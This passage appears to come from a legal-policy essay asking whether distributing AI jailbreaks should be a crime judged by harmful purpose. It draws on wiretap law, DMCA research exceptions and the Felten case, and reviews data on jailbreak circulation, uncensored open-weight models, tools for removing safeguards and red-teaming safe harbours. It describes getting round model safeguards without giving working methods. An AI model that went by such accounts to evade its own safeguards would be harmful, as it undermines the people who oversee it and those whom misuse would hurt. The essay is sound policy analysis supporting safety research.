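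A Senate committee explained in 1968 that it had in mind objects such as a microphone disguised as a cuff link and a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. Having an innocent use would not exempt them. An ordinary microphone picks up the same conversation, so a disguise is needed only to keep the people being recorded from noticing it.

This approach would work for jailbreaks only if the harmful ones looked different, and often they do not. But section 2512 also makes it a crime to advertise *any* device in a way that promotes its use for secret interception. A shop may lawfully sell a baby monitor, but it may not advertise the monitor as a way to eavesdrop on an estranged wife. The distributor's conduct makes the difference even though the device is the same, as in the problem of the identical jailbreaks.

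In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone, and was fined $500,000. His company's business plan, quoted in the indictment, was strong evidence of who the app was for. It predicted that most sales would come from people who suspected their partners of cheating.

Section 2512 exempts communications companies and people working for governments, but not independent researchers. The best-known prosecutions have been against sellers, so we can learn little from them about how the ban affects research.

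### AI tools made to create abuse images

The United Kingdom has recently written purpose into offences about AI itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply a thing that somebody has "made or adapted for use for creating" them. The maximum sentence is five years. In late August 2026, the government's legislation site marked the section "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

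The relevant purpose is that of whoever made or adapted the tool. Someone who only supplied it is guilty unless he proves that he did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The Act contains no general exception for developers, who are protected because they did not make their models to produce such images.

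A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", so the offence could probably cover a jailbreak that someone wrote to make an ordinary image generator produce abuse images. It is less clear whether the offence would cover a general jailbreak that happened to have the same effect.

Creating or possessing abuse images is illegal even for researchers who only want to prevent them. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a speaker in the House of Lords warned that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing". Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed.

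The government responded with a power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to use this defence. According to the factsheet, ministers can also permit organisations to possess the banned generators for testing. A researcher without authorisation would have to rely on the Act's defence for people who act to prevent or detect crime, and would have to prove it herself.

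The same Act contains two other versions of a purpose test. Section 99, which came into force on 29 June 2026, bans making or supplying tools "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. A tool counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think it was, so prosecutors do not have to prove what the maker or supplier actually intended. The maker or supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Home Office published its guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October, so it is too early to know how the offence will affect research.

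Section 77, also not yet in force in August, has the simplest wording. It covers anyone who runs, maintains or moderates an internet service "with the intention of facilitating child sexual exploitation and abuse". According to the factsheet, a provider without that knowledge or intention is not criminally responsible when others misuse the service. This is the closest of the three to a harmful-purpose test, since two people could do identical work on identical websites and only the one who intended to facilitate abuse would be guilty.

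### A harmful-purpose test for jailbreaks

A law based on these precedents could make a person liable if four things were true:

- **Distribution.** The person sold, published or otherwise made a jailbreak available to somebody else.
- **Knowledge.** The person knew that it was a jailbreak.
- **Intended use.** The person's aim, or one of their aims, was for recipients to use it to obtain harmful outputs.
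- **Defined harm.** An output counts as harmful only if a recipient is to use it to commit a listed serious crime or help someone else commit one, or if creating it is a crime in itself.

The first element does not cover writing, possessing or using a jailbreak. If a person uses a jailbreak to commit fraud, the law against fraud already applies. Links would need a further limit, which could be Kaplan's linking test with the harmful aim added.

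The knowledge requirement protects someone who passes on a file without understanding what it does. The person need not know that distributing the jailbreak is illegal. The prosecution of ElcomSoft failed because it had to prove that the company knew its conduct was illegal. There is little reason to repeat that rule here, because someone trying to help with a fraud can tell without legal advice that he is doing something wrong.

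The third element needs careful wording, because "intention" can be wider than it sounds. In English criminal law, a jury may find that a person intended a result if he knew that it was virtually certain to follow, even if he did not want it. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak to millions of readers may be virtually certain that one of them will misuse it. The law should therefore require that the distributor be trying to bring about misuse. The Convention's explanatory report similarly calls for "direct" intent. The Norwegian appeal judges took a similar approach, acquitting Johansen even though they thought he must have realised that people might misuse DeCSS.

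The same argument would usually fail for a seller who has built his offer around fraud, even if he only wants money. His customers pay him because they can commit fraud with what he sells, so their fraud is his means of making money, and the law ordinarily treats a person as intending the means he chooses as well as the end. A seller who offers a jailbreak to anyone, without mentioning crime, would be a harder case, and without more evidence he would probably go free.

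The definition of harm protects researchers more than any other part of the test. A colleague who repeats a published experiment may well get a chatbot to write a scam email to find out whether the jailbreak works. If any forbidden output counted as harmful, the researcher who published the jailbreak would have intended harm. Under the definition above, the researcher did not intend harm, because the colleague will record the email in her results and not send it to anyone.

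The list of crimes should also come from a legislature. AI companies forbid many things that are legal, such as sexually explicit fiction about adults, and a law that treated every forbidden output as harmful would let a company's terms of service define crimes. A reasonable list might include fraud, breaking into computers, sexual images of people who have not consented, and attacks with biological or chemical weapons. Sexual abuse images of children would stay under their own rules, with authorised testing, since even a researcher may not lawfully create them.

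### Proving what a distributor wanted

The obvious objection to a purpose test is that nobody can know a distributor's purpose for certain. A seller can put "for research only" at the top of his website, and a court would have to believe him or guess.

Courts do neither of these things in ordinary cases. People rarely announce that they mean to commit a crime, so juries infer intent from actions. If a man is found in a stranger's garden at 3 a.m. with a lock pick and an empty bag, the jury does not have to believe him when he says he is interested in locks. The German court used the same method when it required outward signs of intention, and so did the US Supreme Court in *Grokster* when it looked at which users the companies had tried to attract.

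Courts have also long dealt with suppliers who sell lawful things to criminals. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company offered discounts for bulk orders and continued its sales after federal officials warned it. The Court accepted that a supplier does not join a crime merely by knowing about it, but held that a jury could infer from this pattern of sales that the company meant to help.

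*People v. Lauria* (1967) reached the opposite result. Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. An appeal court held that this knowledge did not show he intended to further their business. The court might have inferred intent if he had charged them inflated prices, if the service had no lawful use, or if their share of his business had been far out of proportion to normal demand.

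For jailbreaks, the outward evidence would probably be of five kinds.

| Evidence | Suggests a harmful purpose | Suggests another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Promises success at fraud or another listed crime | Describes how the safeguard failed and in which models |
| Price | A premium that only criminals would pay, or a share of their takings | No charge, or an ordinary fee for testing a client's system |
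| Customers | Found on forums that trade in stolen card numbers | Companies, universities, readers of technical journals |
| Private messages | Discuss victims or how to avoid the police | Discuss experiments, or turn away people who mention a crime |
| Support for buyers | Helps a buyer after he has described his scam | Helps a reader repeat a test |

Price alone is weak evidence of a distributor's purpose, because security firms also charge a great deal and some criminals give their tools away. The customer list is better evidence, although a distributor who posts a jailbreak publicly may not know who downloads it. Support for buyers is perhaps the strongest evidence. Someone who learns that a buyer is defrauding pensioners, and then fixes the jailbreak so that it works again, almost certainly wants it to be used for fraud.

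The British case of Goncalo Esteves shows how such evidence can fit together. According to the National Crime Agency, Esteves ran a website where people could check whether antivirus programs would detect their files, and sold software that disguised files from those programs. Security companies check files against antivirus programs every day. But Esteves advertised on a hackers' forum, charged between $7.99 for a month and $90 for a lifetime licence, and helped customers through a dedicated Skype account. He pleaded guilty to computer misuse and money laundering charges and went to prison for two years in 2018. No jury had to weigh this evidence, though its strength may be one reason he pleaded guilty. Much of what Microsoft alleges about Storm-2139 is similar.

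The Oslo judges' uncertainty about Johansen is the best support for the objection, but most of the evidence in the table did not exist in his case. He sold nothing, had no customers to help, and had talked about both Linux and copying films. He may not have had a settled purpose, and acquitting a fifteen-year-old in those circumstances is arguably the right result for a purpose test.

A legislature could make purpose easier to prove by copying section 99 and asking what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. That would reach sellers who are careful about what they put in writing. It could also make a researcher liable for a purpose she never had because of jokes she made, so it would be safer to use this standard for injunctions than for prison sentences.

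## The case that purpose cannot separate the two

A harmful-purpose test is useful only if courts can determine a distributor's purpose and that purpose justifies treating him differently. An opponent can dispute both points. The researcher and the abuser use the same jailbreak, so courts can't tell them apart by examining its design. If courts examine the distributor's intent instead, a fraudster can easily claim to be doing research, and a prosecutor can easily use the test against an unpopular critic. Once released, a jailbreak can also do the same harm whatever the distributor intended.

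The argument is only that purpose is a bad way to choose which releases to ban. Someone who accepts it might want to ban every release or none.

### The same jailbreak for both

A fraudster who copies a researcher's jailbreak may need to add very little to it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, quotes a post apparently by the developers of a chatbot for criminals. Annoyed by press coverage of their product, the developers admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and said that anyone could get equal or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT.

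Software built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is also hard to classify as legitimate or harmful from its design. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use models with their safeguards removed. It found 1,643 and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, because they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. These figures are rough, since an AI classifier sorted the applications and nobody checked its results against human judgement.

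So design sometimes reveals a bad purpose, but usually does not. That counts against a test based on design, but not against a harmful-purpose test, which concerns the distributor.

### Disclaimers and unpopular critics

A court can consider a seller's prices, customers and messages as well as his "for research only" disclaimer, but a careful seller can control that evidence too. He can describe the jailbreak in technical language, turn away anyone who mentions a crime, and never ask other buyers why they want it.

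Hackers already falsely claim to be doing security research. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a Chinese state-linked group that posed as a security researcher while using the Gemini model to look for weaknesses in American targets. Google wrote that this "explicitly blurs the line" between a routine security query and malicious reconnaissance.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A court that took such payments as a sign of honest research would have misjudged this attacker.

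In both cases, though, the company identified the hackers by their other actions, such as choosing real targets or demanding money. Someone who only distributes a jailbreak leaves less of this evidence, because he may never learn how his customers used it. A careful seller could probably satisfy the test, though he would lose some business, since criminals are less likely to find a product that nobody advertises to them.

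A prosecutor looking for signs of bad intent may find more of them in an angry critic's posts than in a polite fraudster's. Corley ran a banner attacking the film studios' trade association, and Johansen joked online about being a criminal. Someone who publishes jailbreaks to embarrass an AI company and jokes about the chaos that will follow could look just as bad.

The harmful-purpose test gives her some protection, because wanting to embarrass a company is not the same as wanting readers to commit a listed crime. But by the time a court rules in her favour, the police may have taken her computer and read years of her messages, and she will have had to pay a lawyer. This complaint and the one about disclaimers are both predictions about a proposed rule, so there are no prosecutions to check them against.

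### Harm without a harmful purpose

The DeCSS courts assumed that releasing the program causes harm whatever the distributor's purpose. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a law that stops people from selling a jailbreak but lets researchers publish the same text achieves very little, because would-be buyers can get it from the researchers for free.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a standard test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, warns that releasing exact prompts may "lower the cost of misuse". It favours publishing overall results and giving the details only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. It also favours this approach because developers could train their models on published prompts, which would spoil the test. The warning about misuse is a sensible judgement about a risk that has not been measured.

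10a Labs provides a better illustration. It found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies of models without safeguards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the accounts belonged to a student who had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds into formats that run on ordinary computers. Models without safeguards were incidental to this work but accounted for 364 of the copies. Nothing in the report suggests that the student wanted anyone to commit a crime, but the copies work as well as anyone else's.

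Even if the harm is equal, purpose might still be a good basis for liability. The law punishes a driver who deliberately runs over and kills a pedestrian much more severely than one who kills her by accident, although the harm is the same. A legislature could also decide that research is worth some harm because it helps developers improve their safeguards, while selling to fraudsters brings no such benefit. The opponent therefore needs to show that researchers' releases cause so much extra harm that it is a mistake to tolerate them.

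Measuring that extra harm would require comparing the misuse that followed a jailbreak's publication with the misuse that would have happened without it. The research on jailbreaks does not come close to making this comparison, and most of it was not designed to.

### How jailbreaks circulate

The earliest studies cover models that developers have since replaced, so they are useful mainly as history. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where anyone could submit a jailbreak and users voted on whether it worked. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced groups of related jailbreaks across platforms. The jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One group's jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because, to avoid detection, members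 had asked each other not to post them publicly.

Paid services appeared at about the same time. *Malla* (2024) examined listings in nine underground marketplaces and found that criminal services built on language models multiplied between April and October 2023. Many sellers seem to have been repackaging the same underlying systems, since Hughes and colleagues say the study covered 212 services that depended on only eight such systems.

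By July 2025, copying a jailbreak from a public platform was an unreliable way to get a forbidden answer. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9 per cent of the jailbreaks it collected had appeared first on Discord. When the researchers tried them on then-current models, those from Discord succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, those from Reddit 2.1 per cent and those from GitHub 1.3 per cent.

These studies can show where people posted jailbreaks and in what order, but they cannot show that a post caused any crime. The first place a researcher sees a jailbreak also may not be where it began. Within those limits, the usual route in these studies starts with hobbyists on forums rather than with academic papers.

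The most useful recent study is by Hughes and colleagues. They took 97,895 threads about AI from cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic, and two of the researchers read about 3,200 closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

The researchers found much interest in jailbreaks but very little sign of success with them. Criminals discussed getting access to unrestricted chatbots far more than anything useful they had done with one. After late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. In 2026 jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, but the methods had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' defences were fairly effective.

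Much of the AI use they did find was for ordinary tasks, such as fixing code or writing website text, which a chatbot will usually do without a jailbreak. They also argue that what experts achieve in a laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals do.

This evidence is also descriptive. The study covered only forums open to anyone, so it missed closed groups, and people who have found a profitable method have a good reason not to discuss it. Google was gloomier, reporting that the underground market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025 and helped less skilled attackers. The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because Google described the products on offer, while Hughes and colleagues looked for buyers who said the products worked.

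### What AI companies caught abusers using

AI companies can see some abuse that the forum researchers cannot, because it happens on the companies' own systems. Company reports from 2025 and 2026 describe people who relied heavily on stolen access and public hacking tools.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, the Storm-2139 network included providers, who modified other people's tools and supplied them to users. The company alleged that members resold stolen access with detailed instructions for making harmful images. If that is true, the providers' purpose would not be hard to prove, even though they did not write the original tools.

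Anthropic described cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen API keys. Other attackers used public software that coordinates several AI agents in an attack. Anthropic warned that anyone who downloads such software gets much of what a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise reported that hackers had tried out a public collection of more than 85,000 real software flaws, which users of a Chinese reporting platform had submitted between 2010 and 2016, presumably to get them fixed. It also described a suspected China-linked group that used Strix, a public security-testing tool, against a Japanese technology firm. Both examples support the claim that published security work can reach attackers against its authors'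 wishes, although neither involves a published jailbreak.

None of these reports can show that the public tool caused the misuse. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that group leaves out anyone whose jailbreak went undetected. The reports have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether an attacker would have succeeded without the public tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that abusers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, which makes it harder to determine how much any one of them contributed.

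### Evidence from software flaws

Software security has much better data. Public databases record when somebody discloses a flaw, when working exploit code appears and when attackers are first known to have used the flaw. Exploit code uses a flaw to break into a system, so publishing it is fairly similar to publishing a jailbreak.

Older research found that disclosing a security flaw increases attacks, at least for a while. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Arora and colleagues that found a short-term increase in attacks after disclosures and after patches. It also cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which found that attacks on a flaw could grow by several orders of magnitude once it was public.

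In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared the change at 13 of these companies after they got access with the change at firms that did not have the model, a method known as difference-in-differences. The difference between the two changes is the effect of access if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

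The companies with access to the model more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which had no access. In a second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, the number of newly disclosed flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws.

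This study has the strongest causal design of any here, but it measures the effect of giving companies a better model. Nobody published exploits for some flaws and withheld them for similar ones, so the study cannot isolate the effect of publishing an exploit. Because the attack counts are also small, the study can rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies but not a moderate rise.

Mosk's raw figures still give a rough idea of how often flaws with public exploit code are attacked. The largest group in the data is 84,790 flaws in the products of thousands of other firms. By late October 2026, 4.75 per cent of them had public exploit code and 1.49 per cent had known attacks. So at least two thirds of the flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack, although some attacks will have gone unnoticed. This suggests that harm doesn't follow automatically from release, but it doesn't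 show that release is harmless, because the flaws that attackers do choose can be very damaging.

### Systems that can and cannot be fixed

The harm a release does also depends on whether anyone can repair the system afterwards. After DeCSS, new encryption could not protect the discs the studios had already sold, and new discs that used it would not have played on customers' existing machines.

| System | Who can repair it | What happens to copies already in use |
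|---|---|---|
| DVDs | Studios and manufacturers, for new products only | DeCSS still works on the old discs |
| Ordinary software | The vendor, with an update | They stay vulnerable until users install the update |
| Online AI service | The company, for all users at once | Users have no copy of the model |
| Open-weight model | The developer, for new versions only | They stay as they were |

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in the best position of the four because it can change a filter for everyone as soon as it learns of a jailbreak, without waiting for customers to install anything. The complaints that Hughes and colleagues found about jailbreaks lasting only days are consistent with this, as is the secrecy of the Discord group in 2023. If abusers try to keep their jailbreaks from the public, publishing one may do them more harm than good.

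But this reply depends on the company acting faster than the people who copy the jailbreak, and on the fix blocking more than the exact text published. So it is a better defence of researchers who warn the company first than of research in general.

It fails for open-weight models. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that people can modify these models without oversight by the original developer, and that methods for preventing misuse were immature. It put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On the forums, some users had turned to older offline models that Hughes and colleagues describe as "frozen in time". These models were slower and much less capable, but a jailbreak for one keeps working.

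People also share AI models with the safeguards already removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. 10a Labs, using a different search method, counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Taking down an original does little to limit access, because the copies are in other people's accounts.

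The same report has the closest thing to direct evidence that releasing a tool increases the supply of models without safeguards. In late 2025 somebody published a free program that made removing safeguards much easier. People produced about 89 new models without safeguards a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

That is a large rise, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. 10a Labs could trace only a little over half of the new models to the program. The rest, roughly 150 a month, still well exceeded the old average, so production was probably growing anyway. Some of those may also have come from the program, because many models carry no record of how their makers altered them.

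More models did not clearly lead to more use, either. The number of new applications built on models without safeguards began to rise in mid-2025, before the program existed. 10a Labs thinks this growth depended more on how easily people could install the models than on how many there were.

### Abusers with their own methods

The remaining reply to the third step is that abusers may already have what the researcher publishes, in which case publication gives them nothing new and the developer learns what to fix. The best evidence again comes from software. Attackers are known to have used 221 flaws in the products of the companies Mosk studied, and they were already using 57 per cent of them when the flaws became public.

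For jailbreaks, the reply probably holds for skilled groups and for people like the members of the secretive Discord group, but it is less convincing for ordinary forum users. Hughes and colleagues point out that new techniques rarely come from the cybercrime underground, which mostly adapts what academics, security companies and governments have invented. A publication could most help people who depend on others' methods, though so far they seem to have gained little from the jailbreaks they found.

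The case against a purpose test is therefore strongest when a researcher publishes an easy-to-use tool for stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, because unskilled people can use the tool and nobody can undo its release. The case is much weaker when she publishes a jailbreak that a company can block within the week, even if her purpose is the same.

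## The case for judging how the research is done and released

Two people with the same purpose can release a jailbreak in very different ways, so a law could judge the release instead of the purpose. The relevant facts would be whether the person warned the company, how long they waited before publishing, how much of the working jailbreak they made public, and who received the rest. Emails and dates can establish most of these facts.

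A rule like this separates the researcher from the seller quite easily. The researcher can report the jailbreak to the developer, wait three months, and publish a paper that leaves out the most dangerous outputs. The seller can't afford to report it, because his customers will stop paying once the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The two approaches differ most in how they treat careless people. Someone who posts a jailbreak for fun, without meaning harm, would not be liable under the harmful-purpose test but could be under a conduct rule, because he warned nobody. The burden of proof may also shift to the researcher. Under the harmful-purpose test, a prosecutor must prove that the researcher wanted harm, but conduct rules are usually exceptions to a ban, so the researcher has to show that she qualifies.

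### The exception for encryption research

Congress tried a version of this in 1998. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the DMCA posed no threat to research on encryption, but the House Commerce Committee was less sure and added an exception, section 1201(g). The House committee wanted researchers to find flaws in encryption before criminals did. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Joint Study of Section 1201(g) of The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, written with NTIA in 2000, it also wanted to help courts recognise a "so-called 'hacker' who seeks to cloak his activities with this defense".

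Section 1201(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lets a person circumvent an access control for good-faith encryption research on four conditions. She must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, and the circumvention must be necessary for the research. She must have tried in good faith to get permission first, but she doesn't need to have received it. She also must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

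To decide whether she qualifies, a court must consider at least three good-faith factors:

- **Release.** Did she publish her results in a way "reasonably calculated" to advance knowledge of encryption, or in a way that helps people infringe copyright or break other laws?
- **Background.** Is she studying the field, working in it, or suitably trained or experienced?
- **Notice.** Did she give the copyright owner her findings, and when?

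The exception also covers tools, but narrowly. A researcher may build a circumvention tool for her own research and give it to a collaborator or someone checking her results. Section 1201(g) does not let her publish the tool for anyone to download. Kaplan found that the DeCSS defendants did not qualify for this exception or the one for security testing.

The first factor has an obvious weakness. When the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments, one commenter called the choice between advancing knowledge and facilitating infringement a "false dichotomy" because the same publication can do both. A paper that includes a working jailbreak can also advance knowledge and facilitate misuse. A court would have to decide which effect matters more without guidance from the statute.

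None of the 13 comments identified an actual effect on research, but they could hardly have done so, because the ban on acts of circumvention was not yet in force. The Office and NTIA concluded that it was too early to recommend changes.

A jailbreak law that copied section 1201(g) would fit AI research badly. The statute defines encryption technology as the scrambling and descrambling of information with mathematical formulas, but a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse a request doesn't scramble anything. The statute also requires a "lawfully obtained" copy, and a person using an online chatbot has no copy of the model. Notice can also go to the wrong person. A researcher whose jailbreak makes a chatbot reproduce a song would have to tell the music publisher, who can't repair the safeguard.

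### The exception for security testing

Section 1201(j) looks more promising because it does not mention encryption. It covers anyone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. But the tester must obtain authorisation from the computer's owner or operator, and merely requesting it is not enough.

Its factors also favor publication less. A court considers whether the tester used what she learned "solely" to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. It also considers whether she handled the information in a way that does not facilitate infringement or other crimes. A conference talk that warns the public about a chatbot would do poorly on the first factor, even if the speaker left out every harmful detail.

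The authorisation requirement would have a perverse effect on AI research. A researcher who jailbreaks a company's chatbot against its wishes has no authorisation from the company that runs the computers. But a researcher who runs a downloaded open-weight model on her own laptop owns the computer, so she can authorise herself. The rule would therefore favour people working on models that nobody can recall or repair, and exclude people testing online services without permission, even though the developer of an online service can act on a warning within days.

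Section 1201(j) allows testers to build and distribute tools if the sole purpose is authorised testing and the tool does not otherwise violate the tool ban. A security firm could probably send such a tool to a client, but anyone who posted one on a public website would probably find it harder to claim that its sole purpose was authorised testing.

### Edward Felten and the music watermarks

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack several technologies it was considering for protecting recordings. Most were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the music. A player that detected the signal could block copying or playback. SDMI offered prizes of up to $10,000.

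Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that reported defeating the watermarks. The team gave up any claim to the prize because accepting it would have meant keeping the methods secret. It planned to present a paper at an academic workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

Shortly before the workshop, Matthew Oppenheim of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten on behalf of SDMI. He asked the researchers not to present the paper and warned that disclosing their findings could expose them to action under the DMCA. Felten withdrew the paper, and the industry then said it had never intended to sue.

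Felten and his colleagues sued in June, asking a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish their paper. They presented it at another conference that August, and nobody sued them for it. The judge dismissed their case in November because he saw no live dispute.

Felten met most of the good-faith factors about as well as a court could expect. He was a professor in the field, he wanted to publish in an academic setting, and the industry had invited the attack and already knew about the results. But the exception in section 1201(g) did not clearly cover him, because a watermark may not count as encryption. And if the watermark was meant to limit copying, the relevant ban was section 1201(b), while section 1201(g) gives a defence only to the bans concerning access controls. Congress wrote the separate exception for reverse engineering to cover tools for bypassing both access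 controls and copy controls, so the narrower scope of section 1201(g) is unlikely to be a drafting mistake.

Felten published his paper within four months and never had to defend himself under the DMCA, so the episode is weak evidence that the courts would have punished him. But it is good evidence that one letter can stop a publication when the researcher can't tell whether an exception applies. A graduate student without Princeton's support might not have tried again in August.

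### A better definition of good faith

The Copyright Office later developed a definition of "good-faith security research" that avoids some of these problems. In the version the Register recommended in 2021, a person must access a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or online services, or of their users.

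This definition improves on section 1201(j). It does not require the owner's authorisation, or a degree or job in the field. The researcher must use the results "primarily" rather than "solely" for the permitted purpose, and they can benefit the public instead of only the owner. However, the DMCA exemption that uses this definition still requires researchers to have acquired the device lawfully or to have permission to test it.

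The US Justice Department borrowed the definition without that condition. Under the policy it revised on 19 May 2022, prosecutors should decline a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct "consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research". The policy is in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors.

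The policy therefore considers both conduct and intent. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a company is not acting in good faith, and the Department of Justice stressed when it announced the policy that claiming to do research was not a "free pass". Considering intent is probably unavoidable, because if a rule covered only dates, recipients and redactions, an extortionist who followed it would have a defence.

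Another part of the policy may matter more to people who jailbreak chatbots. The Department of Justice will not prosecute someone for exceeding authorised access *solely* because she broke the terms of service of a website open to the general public. A person who signs up for a chatbot and jailbreaks it has broken its terms, but that alone should not lead to a hacking charge under this policy.

A researcher is in more legal danger if the company has told her to stop. The department treats a user as unauthorised once she has received and understood an unambiguous written message revoking her access. If she opened a new account after such a message, she could no longer argue that she had only broken the terms of service.

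The policy is guidance for federal prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy To Provide Clarity For Cybersecurity Research* explains. It covers only research on security flaws, so research on bias may fall outside both it and the DMCA exemption.

HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In January 2026 HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the 2022 language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). She thought companies would have to provide the protection themselves unless the department gave further guidance.

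### Safe harbours from AI companies

The best-known proposal of this kind is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Its 23 authors included Reid Southen, whose accounts Midjourney had closed. The paper asked AI companies to make two promises.

Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, make no DMCA claim, and waive any of its terms that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would tell others that she had acted in good faith.

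The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. A company can stop a project without a lawsuit by closing the researcher's account, and Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. They proposed that companies make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, hear appeals openly, and restore accounts closed by mistake.

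In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting systems, and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. The protection would extend to any output that a company's usage policy forbids, so it would cover jailbreaks as well as conventional security flaws.

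OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. Other companies promised to protect only research on traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

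Progress after that was slow. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer of foundation models (the large models on which other AI products are built) offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

HackerOne (2026) then announced a standard version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims against them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists "safety bypasses" among the behaviour researchers may test, which seems to include jailbreaks. *Safe Harbor* also argues that a company should not decide on its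 own whether someone acted in good faith, and that if the two sides disagree, they should look to the usual practices of security researchers.

Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but this does not show that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally controlled outside research more tightly.

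OpenAI, for example, ran a network of outside testers. It selected them by application and assigned them to projects at its discretion. Some contributed as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could also apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse.

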